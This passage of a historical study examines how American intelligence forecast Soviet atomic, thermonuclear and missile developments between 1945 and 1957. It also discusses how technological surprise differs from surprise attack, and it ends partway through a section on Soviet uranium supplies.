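# Technological surprise in intelligence history, from the Soviet atomic bomb to Sputnik

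## American intelligence and Soviet weapons programs, 1945 to 1957

Technological surprise occurs when a country discovers that another has a technical capability its planners assumed the other lacked or would not have until later. The Soviet Union gave American governments several reasons to fear such surprise in the first decade of the Cold War. The Soviets tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, when American analysts thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. They exploded their first thermonuclear device in August 1953, nine months after the United States did, and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957.

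American officials had tried to forecast all of these events, with mixed results. Their forecast for the atomic bomb was off by years. Sputnik shocked the public, but the intelligence services had expected something like it. Most of the forecasters worked in organizations only a few years old and could get little information from inside the Soviet Union.

### A closed country

During the war, the Allies settled the question of a German atomic bomb by sending the Alsos mission, which followed the invading armies into Germany and rounded up its physicists. The Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable* on atomic espionage points out that nobody could do the same in the Soviet Union.

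The police ran the Soviet program. Stalin decided in 1945 to push for a bomb and gave the work to a Special Committee under Lavrenti Beria, head of the NKVD, the ministry for internal security and a forerunner of the KGB. Bukharin, in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, describes how security generals took over key posts in the research institutes and plants. The police also supplied prisoners from at least 15 Gulag camps to build the nuclear sites. As a rule, the authorities did not send prisoners with less than three years left to serve, since a freed prisoner could talk.

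The most important laboratories and factories stood in ten closed cities, most in the Urals and western Siberia. The cities appeared on no map, and documents referred to each by the name of a nearby town and a number. Sarov, where physicists designed the warheads, was called Arzamas-16. Siddiqi (2021), in *Atomized urbanism*, traces features of these towns to the Gulag camps. Residents signed agreements not to disclose even the names of local rivers and lakes, censors read their letters, and aircraft were not allowed to fly overhead. The need for concealment also influenced the engineering. In November 1945 Igor Kurchatov, the program's scientific director, urged Beria to move the first plutonium plant to a lakeshore, because lake water would cool it without towers, whose steam might reveal the site.

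Secrecy was just as strict inside the fences. Uranium went by cover names such as lead, tar and phosphorus, and a former head of the plutonium purification shop recalled that he and his colleagues did not know how much plutonium was in the boxes they sent on. Even a spy in that shop might have learned little about output, and the West had great trouble getting spies in. According to the KGB's own analysis, which Bukharin cites, the service kept clandestine agents out of the country from the late 1940s to the early 1950s. The KGB had reason to exaggerate its success, but the CIA booklet *The Original Wizards of Langley* also reports that the agency had few human sources anywhere in the Soviet bloc. American officials called such countries "denied areas".

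Many of the CIA's first nuclear analysts came from the intelligence section of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb program. According to the CIA historian Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, they first hoped to follow Soviet progress through published papers. But open discussion of atomic research had stopped in the Soviet Union when the war broke out, so analysts had to judge Soviet physics by its prewar level. By March 1948, CIA field reports claimed that no useful scientific information of any kind was coming out of the country.

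When analysts lacked evidence about Soviet weapons, they reasoned from what they knew. A CIA memorandum of October 1949 on Soviet air-to-air missiles took its basic data from missiles that the Germans had been developing during the war. Better ways of collecting evidence came late. By the spring of 1949 the Air Force was routinely sampling the air for radioactive debris, but this could detect a bomb only after it had exploded. For most of the period, American planes did not photograph Soviet plants or test ranges. The U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, first flew over the Soviet Union in July 1956, and the first American photographic satellite followed in 1960.

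### Who made estimates, and for whom

An intelligence estimate is a formal judgment about something one's own side cannot know directly, such as how many bombs another country will have in three years. Analysts set out the reported facts and then infer what is likely. ORE, the CIA office responsible for the early estimates, warned in 1946 that any attempt to gauge Soviet production ten years ahead was "at best educated guesswork".

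The military was estimating Soviet strength before the CIA existed. *The American Joint Intelligence Committee and Estimates of the Soviet Union, 1945-1947* (Valero, 2000) describes a wartime committee that served the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. The committee delivered its first estimate of postwar Soviet behavior four months before the war in Europe ended. It produced estimates until 1958, so civilian and military offices often analyzed the same subjects.

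President Truman set up the Central Intelligence Group in January 1946, and it became the CIA in September 1947. Its Office of Reports and Estimates, or ORE, was supposed to combine what the Army, Navy, Air Force and State Department each knew into one national judgment. The design was a response to Pearl Harbor, which many people blamed on departments' failure to share information. Steury argues that the arrangement had a drawback, because it drew ORE toward broad national questions and away from developments in particular fields.

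The Soviet bomb was meant to be an exception. A Nuclear Energy Group, at first part of ORE, was assigned to track it and supply intelligence to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear work. The interested agencies met in a Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee to agree on a common view. Burr (2009), introducing a collection of declassified documents on the 1949 test, shows that ORE was still repeating the committee's estimate of when the Soviets would have a bomb three days before Truman announced that they had one.

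By then the CIA had reorganized. In 1948 a task force under Ferdinand Eberstadt had warned a commission on government efficiency that misjudging an enemy's science could bring quicker and worse disaster than any other intelligence failure. On 31 December 1948 the agency created the Office of Scientific Intelligence, which absorbed the Nuclear Energy Group and ORE's scientific branch. In October 1949, after the Soviet test, a Scientific Intelligence Committee was set up under CIA chairmanship. The existing nuclear committee was placed under it and renamed the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee.

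The armed services resisted. They were willing to leave basic science to the CIA but wanted to keep weapons intelligence for themselves, and in August 1952 they largely won. A new directive dissolved the scientific committee, except for its nuclear subcommittee, and gave the Defense Department's agencies primary responsibility for intelligence on weapons. Guided missiles had no comparable interagency committee until January 1956, less than two years before Sputnik, and creating one required a ruling by the Secretary of Defense. American intelligence agencies therefore had no agreed forum for debating the first Soviet long-range missile during much of its development.

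General Walter Bedell Smith, who took over the CIA in October 1950, changed how the government made its general estimates. ORE disappeared. In its place came a small Office of National Estimates, which did almost nothing else, and a new document, the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE). The procedure ran roughly as follows:

- The chiefs of the intelligence agencies, meeting as a committee, approved a subject.
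- The office circulated a list of questions, and the agencies sent in contributions.
- Its staff wrote a draft, and representatives of all the agencies argued over the wording.
- The chiefs met again to clear the final text.

The Director of Central Intelligence was responsible for the result. The other chiefs could not outvote him, but any of them could record a dissent in a footnote.

Atomic energy was again a special case, because the nuclear committee itself wrote the yearly estimate of the Soviet program. Mainly scientists could follow these papers. In 1953 the Director ordered the committee to let the estimates office handle the summary and conclusions, the only pages most readers would have time to read. The committee's chairman ignored the order that year and evaded it the next.

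National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs) had a small, senior readership: the president, the National Security Council (the president's committee on foreign and defense policy) and the departments. In the 1950s, an ordinary secret estimate had a print run of a little over 200 copies. Many estimates served as background for a particular policy paper, and the annual estimates of Soviet forces had to be ready in November or December to fit the budget cycle. A date or number in an estimate could therefore affect how many bombers the United States bought.

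### Capability, intention and warning

A capability is what an adversary is able to do, and an intention is what it has decided to do. In *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence*, Abbot Smith, one of the officials who drafted National Intelligence Estimates, explains that the CIA took the idea of capabilities from military intelligence, where an officer lists everything the enemy could do and leaves the commander to prepare for it. One of his examples of a capability is "The USSR can launch a general war." The Joint Intelligence Committee's first postwar estimate reached a conclusion about intention, close to "The Soviet leadership means to avoid war with the United States until at least 1952."

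Smith thought capabilities were a safer subject than intentions, because predicting what a nation will do takes, among other things, "divination, and luck", whereas analysts can check what it is able to do against known facts. He also separated gross capability, which ignores any opposition, from net capability, which allows for it. The number of Soviet bombers is a gross figure, while the number that would get through American air defenses is a net figure and much harder to estimate. Forecasts of new weapons fit his scheme less neatly than estimates of armies do, because they include a guess about intention. When a country will have a bomb depends partly on its industry and scientists and partly on how much its leaders choose to spend.

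Warning can be strategic or tactical. Strategic warning indicates that an event is likely or possible within a broad period. For example, analysts reported in 1946 that the Soviets might produce an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. Tactical warning specifies when, where or in what form an imminent event will happen. A report in mid-August 1949 that the Soviets would test a bomb at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, later that month would have been tactical warning.

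According to a 2003 CIA essay summarized in the Small Wars Journal, tactical warning lets forces already in place deter an attack or limit the damage, while strategic warning gives officials time to move resources and start new programs. Jack Davis, a veteran CIA analyst, accordingly treats strategic warning as a way to reduce the harm when tactical surprise comes anyway. Older documents can mislead readers about this distinction. *Strategic Warning*, an article in the CIA's journal, describes how American thinking long treated warning as a judgment that an attack was imminent, which is closer to what "tactical" means now.

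### Four technologies

A fission bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of certain kinds of uranium or plutonium, the nucleus breaks apart and releases two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. If enough of the material is packed closely together, the reaction multiplies within about a millionth of a second. The bombs of 1945 exploded with the force of roughly 15,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT.

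The principle of the atomic bomb was no secret after the war, and the American government published an official account of its own project in 1945. The hard part was getting the material. Less than one percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that splits easily. A country must either separate out the uranium-235 in very large plants, or run reactors that turn ordinary uranium into plutonium and then extract the plutonium chemically. Both methods require a great deal of uranium, so American analysts paid close attention to how much ore the Soviets could mine.

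A thermonuclear or hydrogen bomb gets much of its power from joining light atoms, which fuse only at temperatures of tens of millions of degrees. A fission bomb supplies that heat, so a country must be able to build one before it can build a hydrogen bomb. In the device that the United States tested on 1 November 1952, radiation from a fission explosion compressed and ignited a separate body of fusion fuel. Designers can enlarge that second part, so the power of such a weapon has no natural limit. The 1952 device yielded the equivalent of about ten million tons of TNT, some 500 times as much as the Nagasaki bomb. Designers can also put a little fusion fuel in or around a fission core, which adds much less power, and people can disagree about whether such a weapon counts as a hydrogen bomb.

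An intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, is a rocket that can carry a warhead between continents. Its engines burn for only a few minutes, and the warhead then coasts through space and comes down about half an hour after launch. A bomber would need many hours and might not get through, but in the 1950s there was no defense against an ICBM warhead. The United States and the Soviet Union both began with the V-2, a German wartime rocket with a range of about 300 kilometers, and with the people who had built it. Valero reports that in October 1945 the Joint Intelligence Committee believed that eight to ten of Germany's leading missile scientists were in Soviet custody.

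A satellite stays up because it moves sideways so fast that the Earth curves away beneath it as quickly as it falls. At an altitude of a few hundred kilometers, this requires a speed of about 7.8 kilometers per second. To reach a target 10,000 kilometers away, a warhead needs a speed of at least about 7.2 kilometers per second when the engines stop, roughly eight percent less. A rocket that can put a given weight into orbit can therefore send at least the same weight from the Soviet Union to the United States, so anyone who knows the weight of a satellite can infer the minimum weight its rocket could deliver.

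Launching a satellite is only limited evidence that a country can deliver an atomic warhead by missile. A modest rocket can orbit a small satellite, but an atomic warhead of the period weighed far more. Reaching orbit also does not prove that a warhead would survive the heat of re-entry or land near its target, and it does not show how many missiles are ready to fire.

### Chronology, August 1945 to October 1957

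| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | The United States drops atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 20 August 1945 | Stalin puts the Soviet bomb project under Beria's Special Committee |
| January 1946 | Truman sets up the Central Intelligence Group |
| 31 October 1946 | ORE issues its first estimate of when the Soviets will have a bomb |
| 18 September 1947 | The CIA comes into being |
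| 31 December 1948 | The CIA creates the Office of Scientific Intelligence |
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb, which American intelligence names Joe-1 |
| 23 September 1949 | Truman announces the Soviet test |
| 30 November 1950 | The CIA issues the first National Intelligence Estimate |
| 1 November 1952 | The United States tests its first thermonuclear device |
| 12 August 1953 | The Soviet Union tests its first device with thermonuclear fuel |
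| 22 November 1955 | The Soviet Union tests a two-stage thermonuclear bomb |
| 4 July 1956 | A U-2 flies over the Soviet Union for the first time |
| 21 August 1957 | A Soviet ICBM makes its first successful long-range flight |
| 4 October 1957 | The Soviet Union launches Sputnik |

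## How technological surprise differs from surprise attack

Unlike the surprise attack on Pearl Harbor, the Soviet atomic test of 1949 hurt no Americans, and American officials learned of it from radioactive dust. But most theory about surprise comes from studying attacks, and it is unclear how much of it applies to an adversary's weapons programs.

### What the theorists mean by surprise

A surprise attack is the use of force at a time, in a place or in a way that the victim is not prepared for. The Israeli scholar Efraim Kam writes that the victim can be surprised by the fact of an attack, its timing, its location or the means used. Technology falls only under the last of these. Meir Finkel explains in *On Flexibility*, a study of how armies recover from surprise, that Kam has two situations in mind. The victim may not know of an innovation, as with the Japanese torpedoes at Pearl Harbor,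 or may know of it but misjudge its effect, as the Israelis did with Egypt's Sagger anti-tank missiles in 1973.

The victim of a surprise attack can have plenty of information and still be unprepared. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter showed that several American agencies each held some of the evidence in 1941 and that nobody put it together. She called the useful reports signals and the rest noise, and much of the noise pointed to a Japanese move south or into Siberia. Zarate and Sokolski (2009), in *Nuclear Heuristics*, quote her finding that there was good evidence at the time for all the wrong interpretations. In *Surprise Despite Warning* (1980), the political scientist Richard Betts moved the emphasis from analysts to leaders, who often receive a warning and fail to act on it in time. Gat (2024), in *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, even claims that every surprise attack attempted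 in the twentieth century achieved surprise.

Michael Handel, who taught strategy at the U.S. Naval War College, treated technological surprise separately in "Technological Surprise in War" (1987). As the title suggests, he meant surprise on the battlefield, where one side gains an advantage by using a new weapon, or an old one in a new way, before the enemy has an answer. Kott (2018) describes the same sequence. One of Handel's examples is the 88 mm anti-aircraft gun, which the Germans turned on British tanks in 1941. According to *Desired organizational characteristics* (2021), which draws on Handel, the British remained unaware of it for several months after its first use.

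Another of Handel's examples is chaff, the metal strips that British bombers dropped to confuse German radar. The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026) recounts that the Germans understood the principle and had tested a similar device, but stopped the work for fear that the British would hear of it and develop a countermeasure. The Germans knew how chaff worked but had no defense against it, so Handel's idea of surprise has as much to do with being unready as with being ignorant.

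Nobody used the Soviet weapons of 1949 to 1957 in war, so a definition of technological surprise that does not require combat suits them better. Under this definition, surprise occurs when planners discover a capability they had not expected, or had not expected so soon. The National Academies use the term "temporal surprise" when a rival develops a familiar technology faster than expected, as the Soviet Union did with Joe-1.

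The newest definition is both broader and more demanding. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a paper for the Hoover Institution, apply the term "strategic technological surprise" to developments that meet three conditions:

- They "significantly and unexpectedly invalidate core planning assumptions".
- They alter a strategic domain.
- They therefore require a major response.

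A technological surprise need not involve an adversary. Langan Riekhof and Lin include penicillin and the printing press, as well as the Chinese AI model DeepSeek. They class the 1949 Soviet test as a surprise of timing, but they put the error at five years or more, when it was a little under four. Under the condition about a major response, whether an event counts as strategic depends partly on how policymakers choose to react to it, as Langan Riekhof and Lin acknowledge.

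Zvi Lanir, an Israeli scholar writing in 1983, divided surprises by how much of the victim's thinking they overturn. In a situational surprise, something the victim had thought possible happens at an unexpected time or place. A fundamental surprise shows that the victim had misunderstood its adversary or itself. Lanir held that Israel suffered a fundamental surprise in the 1973 war, as Shapira recounts in *Early Warning Revisited*, but Shmuel Bar, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy (2025), calls the same event situational. The distinction applies just as easily to technology. A country that expects its rival to build a bomb but gets the year wrong suffers a situational surprise. If it had thought the rival too backward to build one at all, the surprise is fundamental.

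### Decisions and building programs

An attack depends on an order that a leader can give, postpone or cancel at the last moment, and only a few people need to know about it. *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise* (Wirtz, 2024) reports that before 7 October 2023, Hamas discussed the raid only through couriers and secure landlines, while its members talked openly on systems Israel had penetrated about a decision not to renew the fighting.

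A weapon, by contrast, takes years to develop, and the mines and plants behind an atomic bomb leave physical traces. Some governments have based their defense policy on how slowly military power grows. Australia long assumed it would have ten years of strategic warning, though The Forge, an Australian military journal, notes that the government has given up this assumption.

A weapons program also depends on political decisions, which complicates this contrast. Sherman Kent, who headed the CIA's Office of National Estimates, distinguished two kinds of uncertainty in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). Some things, he wrote, are knowable but happen to be unknown to us, such as how many Bison bombers the Soviet Union has. Other things are unknown to anyone, often because nobody has decided them yet. He put future weapons in the second group, including the number of Blinder bombers the Soviets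 would have in five years and the kind of missile defense they would build. He compared asking about such things to asking a man about his holiday plans for next year, since the man may have none, or may change the ones he has.

The Soviet atomic bomb was a mixed case. A well-placed spy could have reported Stalin's 1945 decision to build it, but in 1946 even Kurchatov could not have known in which month he would succeed.

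Physical traces can also be hard to interpret. Kent admitted that the CIA and the Air Force still disagreed about the number of operational Bison bombers, although Americans had photographed the plane in the air and on the ground. In 1963 the agencies had to raise their count of the Bear, another bomber, by some 15 percent.

Preparations for an attack also leave traces. Wirtz cites reports that Israeli intelligence had a copy of Hamas's plan at least a year before the raid and that border monitors watched Hamas rehearse breaching the fence. The two kinds of surprise therefore differ in degree. A rehearsal looks the same whether or not an order to attack follows, but it is harder to find an innocent explanation for a plutonium plant.

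### Different questions

Before a possible attack, a government wants to know whether, when and where the adversary will strike, which are mostly questions about intention. With a weapons program, it wants to know whether the adversary can build the weapon and by what date, which are mostly questions about science and industry. Finkel writes that technological surprise depends less than other kinds on reading the enemy's intentions. If he is right, a government needs different people for the two jobs. An agent close to the leadership is most useful before an attack, while a metallurgist may be more useful for estimating when a reactor will produce enough plutonium.

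The evidence may also differ. The analysts Wohlstetter studied had too many reports, while the CIA's nuclear analysts in the 1940s had almost none. A method for separating signals from noise does not help much when there are so few reports to sort.

Yet victims of surprise attacks often misjudge capability as well as intention. Wirtz reports that days before the Hamas raid, Israeli intelligence estimated that Hamas could breach the barrier around Gaza in only a few places. Hamas broke through in about 30. Officers who had seen the plan did not doubt that it existed, but they thought Hamas could not carry it out. The CIA's *Pearl Harbor Estimating* blames the similar American failure in 1941 on a stereotype of the Japanese, and adds that such stereotypes can distort judgments of both an adversary's abilities and its intentions.

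Mirror-imaging, the assumption that an adversary will reason as one would, also affects both kinds of estimate. In the lecture *Theory of Surprise*, Wirtz treats it as central to the problem of surprise attack. A cautious government assumes that a weaker enemy will not start a war it is bound to lose. Similarly, an engineer may assume that foreign engineers will choose the same method he would and take just as long.

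Wohlstetter came to think that her subject included slow events. In 1979 she wrote about "slow Pearl Harbors", which the Washington Examiner's *A Slow Pearl Harbor* contrasts with the sudden shocks of 1941 and 2001. She had already studied how India obtained the materials for its bomb with foreign aid meant for peaceful uses. Governments deceived themselves in that case even though they were not short of time.

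### Concealment and display

An attacker that relies on surprise has to keep its plans secret, because the same operation would fail against an alert defender. Wirtz explains that surprise temporarily leaves the attacker without an active opponent, so the operation becomes a matter of transport and timetables. This is why surprise attracts weak forces.

A government developing a weapon has more choices than one planning a surprise attack, since a weapon cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it. According to Finkel, Handel recognized two ways of deceiving others about capabilities. A country can hide its strength, as Israel did before 1967, or exaggerate it, as Hitler and Mussolini did in the 1930s. Handel also counted the Soviet "bomber gap" and "missile gap" as exaggeration. Analysts watching for an attack worry mainly about hidden preparations, while those following a weapons program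 also have to ask whether someone staged the evidence they have.

Analysts may also deceive themselves. Tracy, in *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use*, compared what analysts had expected of four Russian weapons with how the weapons performed in Ukraine, and found a difference in every case. Tracy uses "technological surprise" for weapons that do worse than expected as well as for those that do better. Under the narrower definition, which requires an unexpected capability, a disappointing weapon is instead a case of overestimation. The same analysts can both overestimate and underestimate weapons, though, and guarding against one error makes the other more likely.

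Some attackers do not hide their intentions. Wirtz's lecture points out that strong countries often prefer to make open threats, as the United States did before it attacked the Taliban in 2001. But some capabilities lose their value as soon as an enemy hears of them. The British used a device called the Bombe to help read German messages enciphered on the Enigma machine, and kept the device secret until the mid-1970s. Whether a developer keeps a capability secret probably depends on how it works. A bomb, for example, can deter only if others know about it.

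### The price of a false alarm

A false warning of attack does immediate harm. Soldiers go on alert, reservists leave their jobs, and the other side may see the preparations as a threat and make its own. When no attack comes, officials take the next warning less seriously. Kent feared this result when he argued against "worst case" estimates, which assume that an adversary will do everything harmful it can. He thought readers would either tire of the "cry of wolf" or become so afraid that they froze or made a badly wrong decision.

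A false estimate of a weapon costs money and may go unnoticed for years. In the meantime, a government may build forces to match imaginary ones, and its adversary will respond to what it builds. The American strategist Thomas Schelling expected that by the end of a decade the superpowers would be reacting to choices each had made at its beginning. In a passage Finkel quotes, he wrote that the Soviets should have realized in 1957 that their own programs and publicity would help determine what they needed in the mid-1960s.

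Overestimating a weapon wastes money, and it can also contribute to a war. In a 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, American agencies judged that Iraq had continued its programs for weapons of mass destruction. The United States invaded the next year and found no such programs. The estimate was one reason for the war, though not the only one.

### Time to respond

A surprise attack does damage at the moment it surprises, whereas a peacetime weapons test normally gives the other side time to strengthen its defenses, speed up its own programs or negotiate. Gray (2005), in *Transformation and Strategic Surprise*, argues that no country can rule out being surprised, but that the victim can largely control the effects. That seems easier to do after a weapons test than after an air raid.

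But a test does not always come first, at least not one the other side notices. According to Handel and Kott, the other side typically discovers a new weapon when someone fires it, and the British example shows that even then the victim may take months to understand what has happened. Tracy describes long periods of development, when forecasters can believe almost anything about a weapon, interrupted by short wars that test their beliefs. In those conditions, technological surprise gives the victim no more time to respond than any other attack. It may give less, because the victim has to invent a countermeasure as well as recover from the attack.

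Victims of surprise attacks often recover quickly. At Pearl Harbor, the first wave of Japanese aircraft apparently suffered few losses. That wave damaged the island's defenses, but the Japanese had still lost 29 planes by the time the second wave left about two hours later.

Gray also thinks an adversary is unlikely to produce something wholly unexpected, but that someone will almost certainly use a widely available technology in a surprising way. Joe-1 is consistent with his view, since the Americans had invented the atomic bomb and expected the Soviets to build one eventually. But it also shows that a surprise about timing alone can be serious.

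### The atomic bomb in 1945 and 1949

The atomic bomb surprised Japan during wartime in 1945 and the United States in peacetime in 1949. The United States tested a bomb secretly in New Mexico in July 1945 and dropped one on Hiroshima three weeks later. Wirtz's lecture calls this a technological surprise for Japan. American officials hoped the shock would make Japan surrender, but they kept preparing to invade. When the United States learned of the Soviet bomb, the Soviet Union had not used it against a city.

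A Japanese analyst trying to estimate in 1944 when the Americans would have an atomic bomb would have faced much the same problem as the CIA analysts who were trying to predict the Soviet bomb in 1948. He would have needed to know how much uranium the Americans had, how they planned to turn it into bomb material, and how fast they were working. Even with a perfect estimate, he would not have known whether they would use their first bombs at once or test one openly and make demands.

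Estimating a capability can therefore be a distinct task from predicting an attack, even when the capability is later used in one. The United States had time to respond in 1949 because of Soviet choices and the state of the world, but nothing about atomic bombs guaranteed that time.

### Soviet missiles in Cuba

On 19 September 1962 the heads of the American intelligence agencies approved a special estimate of the Soviet military buildup in Cuba. They concluded that the Soviets mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government. They also considered whether the Soviets might install medium- or intermediate-range ballistic missiles, which could reach the United States from Cuba. They wrote that this would give the Soviets a considerable military advantage but would be incompatible with their understanding of Soviet practice and policy. On 14 October a U-2 photographed Soviet missile sites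 in Cuba.

Kent, whose office had drafted the estimate, later reviewed the evidence. Human observers had sent in more than a thousand pieces of information in the six months before the photographs. The CIA's Inspector General picked out eight that could relate to offensive weapons. Kent thought that at most three of these should have made the analysts stop and think, and none of the three had arrived by 19 September. Without direct evidence, the estimators relied on the record of Soviet caution in earlier crises. Kent wrote that they went wrong because they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake."

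Critics told Kent that his analysts should have looked at the world through Soviet eyes. He replied, with some irritation, that they always tried to. He recalled another intelligence service that had set up an imitation Kremlin staff that included former Communists. The group produced perfect Marxist solutions that no actual Soviet leader would have considered.

Even an accurate reading of Khrushchev might soon have become outdated. The CIA's *The Soviet Missile Base Venture in Cuba* (1964) concludes that Khrushchev changed his mind about the probable American response in September and early October, while the Soviets were deploying the missiles.

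Langan Riekhof and Lin list the Soviet deployment of missiles to Cuba under new technological capabilities. But they write that nobody was surprised that the missiles existed, and that the shock came from the Soviet Union's willingness to send them so close to the United States. Under the narrower definitions, the deployment was neither a technological surprise nor a surprise attack, since the Americans already knew the Soviets had such missiles and the Soviets used no force.

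The Cuban missile crisis resembles a surprise attack in some ways. The estimators had to judge what the Soviets would do and where, and the Soviets worked hard to hide it. Wohlstetter (1965), in *Cuba and Pearl Harbor*, found the preludes to the two crises similar enough to compare. The consequences were more like those of a new weapon. Missiles of limited range could suddenly threaten American cities, as if the Soviets had acquired many more ICBMs overnight. President Kennedy had about two weeks between the photographs of the missiles and Khrushchev's retreat.

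Cuba suggests that the more important distinction may be between what an adversary can do and what it will choose to do. If so, technological surprise is a separate problem only to the extent that a forecast depends on ability. The Soviet programs of 1945 to 1957 offer a test of this. American analysts may have got the date of the first bomb wrong because they misjudged uranium supplies and engineering, or how much Stalin was willing to spend. The second error would be much closer to the one they made over Cuba. Sputnik and the missile gap are relevant to the claim that developers, unlike attackers, often gain by publicity or bluff, and the missile gap also shows the harm a false alarm about weapons can do. American leaders' actions after 1949 and 1957 are evidence of how much time a test leaves for a response and whether governments use that time well.

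## Estimating a date from an adversary's resources: the first Soviet atomic bomb

American analysts made at least six estimates of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb between October 1946 and August 1949. They had little evidence from inside the program, so they reasoned from how long the American project had taken and how much uranium the Soviets could get, both of which they thought they could measure. Every date they gave was too late. The closest was January 1950, which a 1947 report gave as the earliest possible date.

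### The official dates

ORE first gave a date on 31 October 1946, in one paragraph of a report on Soviet weapons of many kinds. Its analysts thought the Soviets would probably reach the stage of producing a bomb between 1950 and 1953 and could have a stockpile by 1956. Later estimates changed the dates as follows:

| Date of estimate | Earliest possible bomb | Most likely date |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
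| 15 December 1947 | 1951 | Doubtful before 1953 |
| 1 July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 1 July 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

From December 1947 the estimates came out every six months because Senator Bourke Hickenlooper of the congressional committee on atomic energy had pressed the CIA for them. In their history of the Air Force's detection program, Northrup and Rock quote one agency's director of intelligence, who objected that the optimistic finding of the first in this series would lull readers into a false sense of security.

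President Truman received the next estimate in a memorandum from Rear Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the Director of Central Intelligence. The scan of Truman's copy of this memorandum, the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), has the date 6 July, while a transcription of the CIA text has 25 July. The scan is better evidence, so the later date is probably a copying error. Northrup and Rock give 1 July, which seems to be the date of the interagency estimate that Hillenkoetter was passing on.

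Hillenkoetter told Truman that nothing he had received since December required a change in the argument, but the estimated dates had changed. A bomb by mid-1950 was now "remotely possible", and the analysts named a most likely date, which they had said in December they could not do.

The Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee's *Status of the U.S.S.R. Atomic Energy Project* (1949) kept both dates. It is dated 1 July, though some accounts give 13 July, when the Air Force issued a paper with a copy attached. R. Gordon Arneson, who wrote a cover note for the State Department (1949), thought it was the first estimate to support earlier educated guesses with reliable intelligence. He also explained that the committee assumed the Soviets would solve their remaining problems fairly quickly, because military planners used these papers and wanted to be safe. The earliest date was still ten months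 too late.

The CIA's new Office of Scientific Intelligence repeated the same dates on 24 August, five days before the test. The Air Force staff who detected the explosion had been given an even later date. A chart left over from their briefing on 2 September showed 1951 as the earliest possible year.

Steury observes that ORE's projections became "more precise but less accurate" as the analysts did more work. This is true of the date they thought most likely. In 1946 they named a span of years that began only four months after the actual test, and by 1948 they had settled on a date near the end of that span. But their earliest date improved after December 1947, moving from 1951 to mid-1950.

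Hillenkoetter relied on that earliest date when the congressional committee questioned him in October 1949. He called the mistake an "error of a few months", according to Burr, and denied that the United States had been taken by surprise. The chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, then read out the estimate's most probable date. McMahon had the better case, because a planner who believed the estimate would have prepared for 1953 and treated 1950 as a remote risk.

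### The American project as a timetable

Army engineers had run the intelligence section of the Manhattan Project, and their habits shaped the estimates. Lowenhaupt, who worked in the section, explains in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* that an engineering officer first works out the shortest time a job could take and then judges how much longer it is likely to take.

The shortest time came from the American project. Its scientists had built a small reactor to prove that a chain reaction would work, then large reactors to make plutonium, then a plant to extract the plutonium, and finally a bomb. They started the small reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942 and tested the bomb on 16 July 1945, about 31 months later.

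On 1 June 1947 the analysts reported that the Soviets seemed to have produced only enough uranium metal for a very small pilot reactor. In the worst case, they reasoned, the Soviets had just reached the point the Americans had reached in December 1942 and would take the same 31 months to build a bomb. That gave a date of January 1950, which the report called "the absolute lower limit".

The Soviets had in fact started their first reactor, in Moscow, on Christmas Day 1946.

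| Step | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| First small reactor | 2 December 1942 | 25 December 1946 |
| First large plutonium reactor | September 1944 | June 1948 |
| First test | 16 July 1945 | 29 August 1949 |
| First reactor to first test | 31 months | 32 months |

If the analysts had known the true starting date, the same calculation would have given them early August 1949, about three weeks before the test. Their assumption about the program's speed was almost exactly right, but they dated its start five months too late. Steury writes that American experience did not offer a valid timeline for the Soviet program, but it worked very well as an estimate of the minimum time needed.

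Some of this was luck. The two programs took the same total time because Soviet gains at one stage and losses at another cancelled out, which nobody in 1947 could have foreseen. The Soviets got their large reactor running about four months faster than the Americans had, then took about five months longer to turn its plutonium into a bomb. The Nuclear Museum mentions that the Soviets had difficulty producing plutonium in the two years after their first chain reaction.

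The analysts did have a clue that might have led them to the right starting point. In November 1946 Soviet officials sent a German supplier purity requirements that seemed to come straight from theory, and in February 1947 they replaced them with more realistic ones. The analysts guessed that the Soviets had taken measurements in an incomplete reactor. Lowenhaupt later realized that the Soviets had made the change after starting a working reactor, and wrote that "our guesses were running six months too late."

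By 1948 and 1949 the guesses had drifted further, and analysts generally believed that the first Soviet pilot reactor had started in the middle or later part of 1947. If it had started at the end of 1947, a bomb would follow 31 months later, in mid-1950, the earliest date the official estimates gave.

The analysts got the reactor's date wrong, which put their estimate off by between five months and a year. Their larger mistake was to add another three years for delays, mostly because they thought the Soviets were short of uranium and equipment. This brought the estimate to mid-1953.

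### Uranium as a ceiling

Uranium seemed ideal to measure because every bomb required it and geologists had surveyed Soviet territory before the war. They had found no rich deposits. The United States had access to ore that was at least half uranium, while the Soviets often had to work with ore containing one or two percent.

The American and British governments had tried to keep it that way. Through a joint body called the Combined Development Trust, they quickly gained control of uranium sources outside the United States. They also restricted equipment. In April 1946 the Americans put vacuum pumps on an export control list, which stopped an order that Amtorg, the Soviet trading company in New York, had just placed. The following year the American command in Germany halted shipments of pumps and heat-resistant steel to the Soviet zone.

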